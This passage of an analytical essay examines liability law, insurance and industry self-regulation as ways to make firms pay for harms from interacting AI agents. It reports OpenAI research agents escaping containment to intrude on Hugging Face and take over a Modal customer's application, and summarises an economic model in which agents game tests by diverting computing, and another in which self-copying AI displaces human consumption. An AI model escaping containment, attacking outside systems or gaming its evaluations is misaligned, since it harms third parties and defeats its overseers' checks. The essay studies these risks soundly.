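Imperfect liability still helps a lot here. Even the firm in the last row spends about 50% more than it would with no liability. Courts could in principle correct for poor tracing by awarding four times the damage whenever they catch a firm, but a firm with $40 million couldn't pay the resulting $360 million.

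Negligence can work better than strict liability against a firm with limited assets. Suppose courts excused any firm that spent $900,000 on precautions. The firm with $40 million could spend that and face only its own expected loss of $100,000, for a total of $1 million. If it spent $532,000 instead, it would face expected losses of $632,000, for a total of about $1.16 million, so it would choose to spend the $900,000. In this example, the incentive fails only when assets fall below about $30 million. But courts must set the standard at the right level and firms must know what it is, and no such standard exists yet for how an agent should behave among thousands of others.

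The large AI developers could pay $90 million. A start-up that rents their models and releases its own agents might not be able to, and a person running an open model at home could not. A large company can put a risky activity into a subsidiary with few assets, though courts sometimes hold the parent company liable anyway. Almost no firm could pay damages for losses on the scale of the flash crash.

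### The law in December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles a question the 1985 directive left in doubt. Several of its provisions suit cases where agents from different firms interact. When judges decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that connect to it, so a manufacturer can't simply blame the other agent. If several firms are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. Manufacturers can't use a contract to exclude their liability to the victim.

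The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely.

But only individuals can claim under the directive, so the bakery could not use it if it were a company. Individuals can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Purely financial loss doesn't qualify. If two firms' heating agents in a block of flats worked against each other and scalded a tenant, the tenant could claim, but a tenant who was only left with a €5,000 bill would have to rely on some other law. The directive also exempts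 free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and it normally lets a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

A second proposal would have helped with some of the claims that this directive leaves out. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered fault-based claims under national law. If a victim proved a relevant fault and its link to the AI system's output was reasonably likely, courts would have presumed that the fault had caused the output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Companies that suffer losses must therefore rely on national law, which varies. French law generally allows claims for purely financial loss caused by fault, while German law usually doesn't.

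In the United States, state law mostly governs liability for AI. Victims have rarely won product liability claims over software, partly because courts have often treated it as a service or as information. That may be changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide.

California has gone furthest on the question of autonomy. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation, foreseeability and its share of the fault, so the forty buyers of flour could still make their best arguments. Another California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Only the state's attorney general can seek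 its penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, so it doesn't compensate victims. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

Some politicians want federal law to override state rules on AI, which lawyers call preemption. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't override a state's negligence law, but an act of Congress could. The passengers' case against CrowdStrike shows that a federal statute can completely block a claim even when Congress wrote it for a quite different purpose.

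### How the rules bear on the Hugging Face intrusion

The new EU directive would not have helped Hugging Face, even if it had applied in July 2026, because Hugging Face is a company, its systems were professional property, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never put on the market. An individual user whose private files the agents had destroyed would have had a better claim in principle, but the research model's unreleased status would still have been an obstacle.

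A negligence claim in an American court would be fairly strong on causation, because OpenAI publicly traced the activity to its own models. The parties could argue about whether OpenAI owed a duty of care, since a firm that tests models able to break into computers can foresee danger to computers outside the test. They could also argue about fault, particularly whether OpenAI's containment and monitoring met the standard of a careful laboratory at that time. A court would also have to decide whether Hugging Face's clean-up costs followed from interference with its property or were purely financial.

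Claims for trespass or under anti-hacking laws might avoid the dispute over financial loss, but they usually require some kind of intent. OpenAI did not ask its agents to attack Hugging Face, and as Tang and Saadé observe, an AI agent has no intent that the law recognizes. If California law applied, AB 316 would stop OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the agents acted autonomously.

The Modal customer whose application an agent took over might also have a contract that limits what it can recover from Modal. Tang and Saadé say responsibility might fall on the developer, the platform, the firm that deployed the agent, the person it acted for or anyone who manipulated it. In this incident OpenAI was both the developer and the firm running the agents, which removes much of the difficulty of deciding who is responsible.

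### Does liability discourage research?

OpenAI's disclosure gave Hugging Face evidence it would otherwise have lacked. CrowdStrike's candour also weakened its legal position. When Ellerbe allowed the claim of gross negligence, she cited a public statement by the company's president that it had done something "horribly wrong".

If a firm studies how its agents might harm outsiders and records its findings, a victim's lawyer can use the report to prove that the firm knew of the danger. A court may then treat the firm's carelessness as recklessness and award punitive damages. A cautious lawyer for the firm might therefore advise it not to commission the study.

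The worked example gives an idea of how large this effect could be. Take the firm that pays for one outside loss in four and spends $470,000, which leaves it with expected losses of about $570,000. A study that halved the chance of failure would save it about $285,000. But suppose the written findings also doubled the proportion of outside losses it had to pay for, from a quarter to a half. The study would then save it only about $88,000. If the study reduced the risk by less than about 41 percent, the firm would be better off not knowing, although outsiders would still gain. (The doubling is invented, and spending stays fixed.)

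Ignorance is a limited defence, because a negligent firm is liable for dangers it should have known about as well as those it knew about. US courts generally expect manufacturers to keep up with expert knowledge in their field. A firm that decided not to test its agents could look worse to a jury than one that tested them and made an honest mistake. Under truly strict liability, a firm would pay for the harm regardless of what its records showed it knew, so it would have much less to fear from research and more to gain from it.

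Once a published paper shows that a common message format lets strangers give orders to agents, every firm that uses the format should know about the flaw. The paper helps victims prove fault, and in Europe it can also defeat the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. This gives firms a stronger incentive to repair the flaw, but also another reason not to fund the research.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much AI research lawyers have prevented. Delaney and colleagues list other reasons companies may keep safety work unpublished, including commercial advantage, national security and the effort of writing a paper. A study abandoned for fear of lawsuits would look the same as one abandoned for any of these reasons.

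Lawmakers and researchers have proposed safe harbours, which protect people from certain legal consequences if they meet set conditions. The US federal rules of evidence already offer a limited form of this protection. A victim can't use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant had been negligent. The rule keeps firms from leaving a hazard in place for fear of looking guilty, but it doesn't cover a study done before the accident. Lawmakers could extend similar protection to safety research, which would deprive victims of some evidence but not of their right to sue.

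Other proposals protect the firm more broadly. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would give developers that publish certain technical details immunity from some lawsuits over errors made when professionals such as doctors use their systems. As first written, SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given developers certified by a state-approved private body a defence against some injury and property claims. Such certification could fail as the TRUSTe seal did. There is also no good test yet of how an agent behaves among other firms' agents, so developers might gain protection for harms that the certifier never examined.

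Outside researchers face a different legal threat, because companies can sue them or cut off their access for breaking terms of use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to do this to people who test their systems in good faith. Such a promise would not limit victims' legal claims. But a researcher who tests how agents from twelve firms interact would need permission from all twelve.

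## Can insurance make firms pay for system-wide risk?

A firm that victims could sue for $90 million will usually want insurance, and its insurer then stands to lose money if the firm is careless. The insurer can turn away reckless firms, inspect the rest, charge careful ones less, and refuse a claim if the firm skipped an agreed precaution. Economists and lawyers call this private regulation. Where the law makes insurance compulsory, it can even influence judgment-proof firms, because they must pay the premium before any harm occurs.

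Insurers have improved safety this way before. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that American property insurers helped to found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, which was causing fires, and that the laboratory's mark became in practice a condition of getting insurance. Anaesthetists and their malpractice insurers later pooled confidential claims files, worked out what had gone wrong, and published better practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who adopted them. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better monitoring equipment introduced in the same years would have saved some of those patients anyway.

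(Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents and so gains if firms think they need such cover. The 37 authors also include people from insurers, AI developers and universities, and one from the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, which lists the report among its research.)

### What the premium has to do

Suppose the firm in the worked example is strictly liable for the outsiders' $90 million and insures that liability in full. If it spends $216,000 on precautions, its insurer can expect to pay out $2.85 million a year. If it spends $900,000, the insurer can expect to pay out only $900,000 a year. An insurer that can see the precautions will offer a discount of up to $1.95 million for the extra $684,000 of spending, and the firm will take it.

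If the insurer can't see the firm's precautions, it has to charge the same price however much the firm spends on them. The firm then counts only its own $10 million loss and goes back to spending $216,000. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once somebody else pays for the damage. Victims are still compensated, but failures are as frequent as they would be with no liability.

Liability insurance also makes firms pay for a risk only if they could be held liable for it. If nobody can successfully sue the forty firms whose agents bought up the flour, their insurers expect to pay nothing for such a rush and won't charge for the risk. The bakery could insure its own lost sales, but then it would pay the premium even though it can't prevent the shortage.

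A large insurer might still have reason to act. Trout and colleagues compare the problem to fire, because a fire-resistant roof also protects the neighbours and one insurer may cover much of the street. An insurer that covered 30 percent of the losses in an agent ecosystem would get 30 percent of the savings from a precaution that protected everybody, far more than any single firm would. Its competitors would get the other 70 percent for free, so insurers can free ride too. Trout and colleagues observe that no insurer has enough reason to pay by itself for research on accumulated risk. They guess that no more than fifty people in the world study failures among interacting agents full-time.

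### Why correlated losses are hard to insure

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million loss. Claims average $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how much a typical year differs from the average, is about $3.1 million, and claims stay below $20 million in more than 99 years out of 100.

Now suppose all the customers rely on the same AI model and fail together or not at all. Average claims are still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It needs money ready for that year, and the investors who provide it want a return. At 8 percent (an invented figure), the insurer has to charge about $83,000 per policy, compared with $10,700 when losses are independent. Few firms would pay $83,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $1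 million.

Selling more policies helps only if losses are independent. With 10,000 policies, the standard deviation of losses then drops from 31 percent of the average to 10 percent. If all customers fail together, the larger insurer faces a $10 billion loss. Even if only a tenth of each customer's risk came from the shared model, the insurer with 1,000 policies would still face a $1 billion loss one year in a thousand.

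Insurers normally pass their largest risks to reinsurers, which insure insurers and spread the losses around the world. A hurricane in Florida doesn't cause an earthquake in Japan, so a reinsurer can cover both. But a faulty AI model could fail in both places at the same time. Trout and colleagues report that three developers supply more than 80 percent of the business market for large general-purpose models. They add that many application developers keep a backup from another supplier, which should limit the damage from a simple outage. A backup wouldn't help much against a subtle error that nobody noticed for a month.

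Correlated losses can be easy to trace, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. A court ruling can also cause them by making thousands of firms liable at once for something insurers thought was lawful. Insurers therefore need liability law to be strong and predictable, but AI liability law is not yet predictable.

### What insurers did about AI in 2025 and 2026

Most business insurance policies don't mention AI, and insurers have generally paid AI-related claims under them because no wording excluded those claims. Lawyers call this "silent AI", as Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?*. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such silent coverage. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some people in the industry think warnings about silent coverage are overstated, and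 point to AIUC's interest in selling specialist cover.

Insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI. The most important come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that drafts standard wording for American insurers. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes what ISO's three forms remove from general liability policies, which cover businesses' liability for injuries and damage to others.

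| Exclusion | Date | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO form CG 40 47 | Available from January 2026 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI |
| ISO form CG 40 48 | Available from January 2026 | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| ISO form CG 35 08 | Available from January 2026 | Bodily injury and property damage from generative AI, under cover for products and completed work |
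| W.R. Berkley's own form | Reported November 2025 | Any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI |
| ISO forms for AI agents | Being drafted in July 2026 | Not yet settled |

The ISO forms are optional. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurance groups, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, have filed to use AI exclusions, and that state regulators have approved over 80 percent of requests. But insurers that file don't have to use the exclusions, and AIG said when it filed that it had no current plans to use its own.

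Insurers have also retreated more from AI risk in some kinds of insurance than in others. Cyber insurers have mostly been clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI rather than excluding it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that some losses were insured, some were excluded, and some were "silent", meaning that the policy neither explicitly covered nor excluded them.

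CSIS cites a bleaker table from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, which sets 14 AI risks against eight types of policy and marks about 80 percent of the combinations "excluded". That percentage overstates the gap in coverage because a firm needs only one of its policies to cover a given loss. Insurance against employment claims, for example, is not meant to cover a stolen patent. Two American insurance scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, partly because insurers were already paying some claims under existing policies.

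Some insurers now sell policies written for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered one that pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla AI covers failures such as false outputs, up to $25 million per customer. AIUC, which launched in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025), offers up to $50 million and requires customers to pass an audit against its own safety standard, with new tests every quarter. Because the audit shows the insurer what precautions the customer takes, this is fully private regulation.

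These policies suit a firm's own losses and harm that outsiders can trace to it, but they are less suited to system-wide losses. Insurers currently limit their exposure to such losses by capping payouts and by excluding large failures at the companies that supply the models. Trout and colleagues recommend these exclusions for now, and say it is an open question how a policy should treat feedback loops between agents. Claims Journal also found that some insurers were discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many organisations. The general liability exclusions make less difference here, because those policies mainly cover injury and damage and usually would not have covered the bakery's purely financial loss anyway.

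### Has cyber insurance made firms more secure?

Cyber insurance is the closest test of private regulation for AI, because insurers have sold it since the late 1990s against a danger that also changes quickly. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* gives a hopeful account in which applicants fill in long questionnaires about their safeguards, those with better safeguards pay lower premiums, and good practice spreads.

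Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2025 study that CSIS summarises. In their account, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked for little security and checked it inconsistently. *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, a 2020 review by Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore, considers how insurers assess customers' security, prescribe precautions and help after an incident, and identifies market conditions that limit how much this achieves.

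When insurers compete hard for customers, one that requires an extra login check for every employee will lose business to one that doesn't. Ransomware losses drove premiums up sharply in 2020 and 2021, and Trout and colleagues think earlier minimum requirements might have limited the increase. Insurers have since largely agreed on some basic controls, including the extra login check. Woods and Moore wrote before most of this happened, so their review may understate what insurers can demand after heavy losses.

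Insurance's effect on security is hard to measure. Insured firms may be more secure than uninsured ones because insurers improved their security, because careful firms are more likely to buy insurance, or because insurers rejected careless applicants. A simple comparison of the two groups can't separate these explanations.

Cyber insurance can also make outsiders worse off. Suppose criminals lock a firm's data and demand $1 million, and refusing would leave its insurer covering $3 million in lost business and repairs. The insurer saves $2 million by paying, and the criminals can spend the $1 million on attacking somebody else. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that such payments helped finance the ransomware trade.

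Schwarcz and Wolff also doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that reward safety. In a reply, the Institute for Law & AI argues that insurers could do more to reduce harm, but calls for intervention to make this happen. The two sides disagree less than it seems, since neither expects the market alone to lead insurers to promote safety.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

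In the 1950s private insurers wouldn't cover American nuclear power stations at a price that electricity companies could afford. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has renewed repeatedly, most recently until 2065. Each operator must now buy about $500 million of private liability insurance per site. If an accident does more damage than that, the operators of all the reactors in the country must contribute to a pool, which Trout and colleagues put at about $13 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability at the total of the insurance and the pool. If damage exceeds the cap, Congress must consider further compensation, but the Act guarantees no fixed sum.

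Split among roughly a hundred reactors, the pool comes to about $130 million per reactor. An operator with one reactor would owe that amount whether the accident happened at its own plant or at one a thousand miles away. This gives it as much reason to worry about other operators' carelessness as about its own, which system-wide risk calls for and ordinary liability doesn't provide. But each operator would get only about a hundredth of the pool's savings from improving safety at another plant, so operators need a joint body to do the inspecting.

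The nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The institute accredits training and sends teams from one company to inspect another, and an insurer owned by the operators gives discounts for good results. Serious incidents have since declined sharply. Trout and colleagues consider this arrangement one of the best examples of insurance improving safety.

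That insurer, however, mainly covers damage to the operators' own plants and lost production. Three Mile Island had shown operators how large their uninsured losses could be. Federal regulators tightened their rules in the same years, and every operator feared that another accident would turn the public against the whole industry. The record supports the claim that mutual insurance and peer inspection can reduce accidents when members stand to lose a lot themselves. It provides much less evidence about the compulsory liability layers, and no accident has yet required the pool to pay.

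The cap weakens the industry's incentive to prevent the largest disasters, because damage beyond about $13.5 billion costs it nothing more. The law deliberately makes operators judgment-proof above that amount. In return, victims are assured of compensation up to the cap, and the country gets nuclear power stations that companies might not have built otherwise.

### Terrorism insurance after 2001

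The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers more than $40 billion, and many then excluded terrorism from their policies. Lenders had required borrowers to carry terrorism cover, so some large construction projects stopped. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required insurers to offer this cover again and committed the government to sharing the largest losses.

Under the current rules, an insurer first pays claims worth 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80 percent of the rest if the Treasury certifies the event as terrorism and total losses exceed $200 million. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1 billion in claims would pay $360 million, and the government would pay $640 million. The scheme does not cover losses above $100 billion a year. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, although the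 Treasury can recover money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policyholders.

The Act brought cover back, as intended, but there is little reason to think it made buildings safer. An insurer that expects the government to pay most of a huge loss has less reason to charge more for a risky building or to avoid insuring ten towers on one street. Trout and colleagues call the scheme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged moral hazard. Owners also have limited ability to prevent terrorism, and guarding one building well may only lead attackers to choose another.

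### What a scheme for AI would have to add

Trout and colleagues, like CSIS, prefer the nuclear model for AI catastrophes, in which the industry pays first and the government covers losses beyond the industry's share. CSIS makes three other recommendations: a national database of AI incidents, a working group of regulators to examine the exclusions, and licences for independent bodies that verify AI systems. Fathom, which devised the licensing idea, funded the CSIS paper. The database would help most with pricing, since insurers have little record of what AI failures cost. Verification would address moral hazard within one firm, but it would provide little information about how that firm's agents interact with other firms' agents.

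Trout and colleagues want insurers to build shared data, standards and catastrophe models, and to fund work on "circuit breakers" that would slow or isolate groups of misbehaving agents. They think the industry could offer cover in the billions by 2030. For the largest losses they suggest several sources of money, including a mutual, an insurer that the leading AI developers would own together. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, develops this idea, with the mutual enforcing standards, reviewing incidents and pooling safety research. (Dattani helped to found AIUC.)

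A mutual could give developers a strong reason to monitor one another. If five members equally backed a $13 billion pool, a disaster at one of them would cost each of the others $2.6 billion. The mutual would also give members a reason to pay for research they could all use. But the members would be fierce competitors inspecting one another's secrets, and they might agree on weak standards or use strict ones to keep out newcomers.

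The larger difficulty is that a mutual insuring its members' liabilities pays only when a member is liable, and contracts can limit that liability. OpenAI's standard terms limit its total liability to a business customer to what that customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that other developers have similar terms. If a customer paid $50,000 in fees over a year and then lost $5 million because of a faulty model, the developer, and therefore the mutual, might owe only $50,000. Trout and colleagues recognise that liability law may also have to change, and they discuss strict liability for some catastrophes and rules that would spread unpaid damages across the industry. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses.

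The scheme would also need a clear rule for when it pays. CSIS observes that the locations of nuclear reactors are known, whereas firms have connected AI models to millions of business processes. CSIS proposes that the law define in advance a category of model failure, a minimum loss and an official who certifies the event. Such a rule would cover a defective model that misleads thousands of firms, but not a flash crash in which no program was defective.

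A rule based on the damage would include such a crash. Some farmers already have index insurance, which pays when a measurement such as rainfall passes a set level, whatever the cause. An AI pool could pay when, say, deliveries across a market fall by half within a day, and could charge each firm according to how many agents it runs there. The firms would then be paying for system-wide risk. But a firm whose agents made rushes less likely would pay the same rate as one whose agents made them worse, unless the pool could tell the two firms apart. Telling them apart requires research on interacting agents, which few people are doing.

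A cheaper first step is to make insurers estimate the losses. The US Treasury's insurance office already asks insurers each year to estimate their losses from a specified hypothetical terrorist attack, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. An outage at one large developer would be the easier scenario to model, because cyber insurers have modelled cloud outages for years. To model a rush by thousands of AI purchasing agents, insurers would have to ask their customers which agents they use, what information those agents follow and how much they can order without a person's approval.

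## Could companies correct the neglect without outside pressure?

An insurance pool that covered rushes by thousands of agents would need new laws and years of work. Companies might make such a pool unnecessary by dealing with shared risks for their own reasons. Economists have described several ways this can happen, and in 2026 AI companies took some expensive steps that no law required.

### Large firms, bargains and customers

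In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a group can obtain a shared good if one member benefits so much that it would pay the whole cost alone. Olson expected this mostly in small groups with one or two dominant members. AI developers look like such a group, since three of them dominate the business market.

Even a dominant firm spends too little on prevention. In the worked example, a firm that bore 10 percent of the loss spent $216,000, when $900,000 would have been best. A firm that bore 30 percent would spend about $448,000. That is only half the best amount, but it would achieve about three-quarters of the saving that an increase from $216,000 to $900,000 would bring, because the first precautions reduce the loss most per dollar.

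Olson's argument, however, depends on a firm's share of the losses, not its share of sales. A developer that supplies 30 percent of all purchasing agents loses very little when a bakery can't buy flour. It would lose a lot if a disaster turned the public against AI agents, just as nuclear operators feared a backlash against nuclear power after Three Mile Island. Fear of a backlash gives large developers a reason to prevent spectacular failures, but not the undramatic ones that nobody blames on them.

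In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase argued that if people can bargain at no cost and the law is clear about who may do what, they will agree on whatever arrangement creates the most value. Suppose a rancher's cattle will eat $1,000 of a farmer's crops unless somebody builds a $600 fence. The rancher will build it if he is liable for the crops; otherwise the farmer will. But Coase also stressed that real bargaining is often expensive. A thousand firms that each wanted a safety agreement with every other firm would need 499,500 contracts.

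A platform can cut that number to a thousand by requiring every firm that connects an agent to accept the same rules. An online marketplace has good reason to do this, since a rush that empties its warehouses will annoy its customers, but it has much less reason to care about a shortage that its rules push onto another marketplace.

AI agents may also make bargaining easier. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses research on programs that can read one another's source code before they act. Such programs can cooperate even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because each can commit to cooperating only with programs that will do the same. But owners can choose how readily their agents concede. If both owners choose agents that walk away rather than concede, the agents may fail to reach deals that both owners wanted. Easier bargaining also doesn't help bystanders who have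 no agent in the negotiation.

Customers might refuse to use agents that treat other people badly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a similar effect among job applicants in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

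That is first-hand testimony, though from someone with a company to promote. The effect also requires a practice that outsiders can see, such as publishing safety tests, which an applicant can check. Customers can't easily find out how a purchasing agent would behave in a rush to buy flour, and those who did might well prefer the agent that buys it first.

The simplest argument that they could is that protecting each firm separately also protects its neighbours. This is often true of break-ins and escapes. An agent that can't leave its test environment can't attack anybody, and OpenAI's own losses in July gave it reason to want better containment, even without concern for outsiders. But containment would not have helped in the flour shortage, because the buyers' agents were working as intended.

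### Pinter's model of market discipline

Market prices might restrain misbehaving agents even if nobody sets out to restrain them. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, works out when this would happen. (Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but writes in a personal capacity.)

In the model, each firm hands its computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent puts an amount a into useful work and diverts an amount b to something the owner doesn't want, such as making software pass its tests without making it work. The firm then hires workers to use alongside the useful computing. The agent cares about the firm's expected profit, but also about a "proxy score" for apparent success, which rises with diversion at a diminishing rate. An agent that diverts anything will keep diverting until

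m × γY/a = ψ/(b₀ + b).

The left side is the expected profit lost by diverting one more unit. Y is output, γ measures how strongly output depends on useful computing, and m is the share of profit the firm expects to keep after allowing for disasters. The right side is the gain in the agent's score, where ψ measures how much the agent cares about the score and b₀ controls how fast the gain shrinks.

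If agents everywhere start to divert more computing, firms have less useful computing for people to work with, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Scarce computing and cheap labour make each remaining unit of useful computing more profitable, which gives agents a reason to stop diverting. Pinter calls this price discipline. It limits the damage but doesn't undo it, and it works only on agents that give some weight to profit.

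Shared risk weakens the discipline. The more capacity all agents divert in total, the more likely a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. A disaster reduces profits but not the agents' scores, so as it becomes more likely, m falls and useful work becomes less attractive relative to gaming the tests. Agents then divert more capacity.

If this feedback is strong enough, the same economy can end up in very different states. In one of Pinter's examples, a disaster destroys 99 percent of output. If agents expect little diversion, they divert about 3 percent of capacity, and the chance of disaster under the formula is about 14 percent. If they expect a lot, they divert about 87 percent, and disaster is nearly certain. Pinter chose these numbers to show that such an economy is possible, not to describe a real one.

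The model also covers how much capacity firms install. Each firm is too small to affect wages or the risk of disaster, so it takes both as given. But when all firms expand, they bid up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and encourages diversion. The extra diversion makes a disaster more likely, which encourages still more diversion. Firms therefore install too much capacity. In Pinter's example, they choose 1 unit when about 0.86 would be best for people. This result holds only if agents already divert something and a rise in expected diversion causes a smaller rise in actual diversion.

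The conclusion can reverse when there are two industries. Suppose consumers want software and devices together, and software agents divert a lot while device agents divert very little. If device makers install more computing, devices become plentiful and software relatively scarce. The price of software then rises, so useful work on software pays better and software agents divert less. Device makers ignore this benefit because it arises in another industry, so they install too little.

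In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert 61 percent of capacity in one industry and 0.25 percent in the other. A small tax on capacity makes people better off if it applies to the first industry but worse off if it applies to the second. Pinter tried 27 settings for how much the agents care about their scores, and a small expansion of the second industry helped in 25. The reversal disappears if buyers can easily substitute one product for the other.

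Pinter uses "verification" to mean checks, such as hidden tests, that make diversion less rewarding. Perhaps the most surprising result is that firms in the model verify too much when there is no shared risk. When all firms verify more, useful production grows and wages rise, which lowers the return on useful AI work and partly cancels the improvement. With shared risk, more verification also makes disasters less likely, and the net effect could be good or bad. Moving a little money from capacity to verification helps more reliably than only spending more on verification, because agents divert less while useful output stays about the same.

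The model gives mild reason to doubt that companies can correct the neglect alone. Prices correct some of it, but no single firm has any reason to reduce the shared risk. The model also leaves out an important kind of failure, because its disasters come only from diverted capacity and the agents that bought up the flour did not divert any.

Other assumptions give a much worse result. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. If nobody can reliably distinguish machines that copy themselves too readily from good ones, the copiers take over and human consumption falls to zero. The case is extreme, but it shows that the restraining effect of prices depends on what buyers can observe.

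To gauge the real magnitudes, Pinter asked four language models, three times each, to imagine 10,000 software firms over one year and estimate the main parameters. With their central answers, agents divert between 1 and 6.6 percent of capacity, and the chance of a common disaster is between 0.1 and 1.3 percent. Shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion, so there is little amplification for now.

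This is very weak evidence. The language models' answers are guesses, and the low level of diversion comes largely from those guesses, so the calculation can't confirm it. Because the four language models have similar training data, their twelve answers are also far from independent. They also gave pessimistic scenarios, and in two of these the chance of disaster was about 68 and 83 percent. Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory and suggests estimating the model from data on how much capacity agents actually divert.

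### What companies have done

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most such efforts are still voluntary. These efforts mainly concern what one company's model might do, or what a criminal might do with it. The forum's members make the models but don't see most of what happens when agents deployed by thousands of other firms interact.

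The Linux Foundation, which hosts software that competitors develop together, comes closer to the problem. In June 2025 Google gave it Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different makers communicate. That December Anthropic gave a new body within the foundation its Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data. Rivals will evidently contribute to a shared good when it makes their own products more useful. A common protocol is also a sensible place for protections such as proof of who owns an agent. But its main purpose is to connect more agents, and a flaw in it would affect everyone who uses it.

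Companies gave up more when they paused work in 2026. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first big stage of training, for its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei may extend the six-week delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by then (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

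Anthropic's six-week delay may gain very little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for AI research. Lifland expects that rule to matter more if the company keeps it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. All these figures come from simulations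 of something that has never happened, and Lifland considers them very uncertain.

They also measure only delay, so the forecast is not evidence for or against a gain in safety. If Anthropic's engineers spend the six weeks repairing their containment, the model could arrive two days late but be much safer than it would have been.

| What companies did | Own loss | Traceable outside loss | System-wide loss |
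|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threat information through the Frontier Model Forum | Helps | Helps | Little effect |
| Developed common agent protocols | Helps somewhat | Helps if agents must identify their owners | Could help or harm |
| Paused training at OpenAI | Helps | Helps | Little direct effect |
| Delayed pretraining at Anthropic | Helps | Helps | Gives others a few more days |

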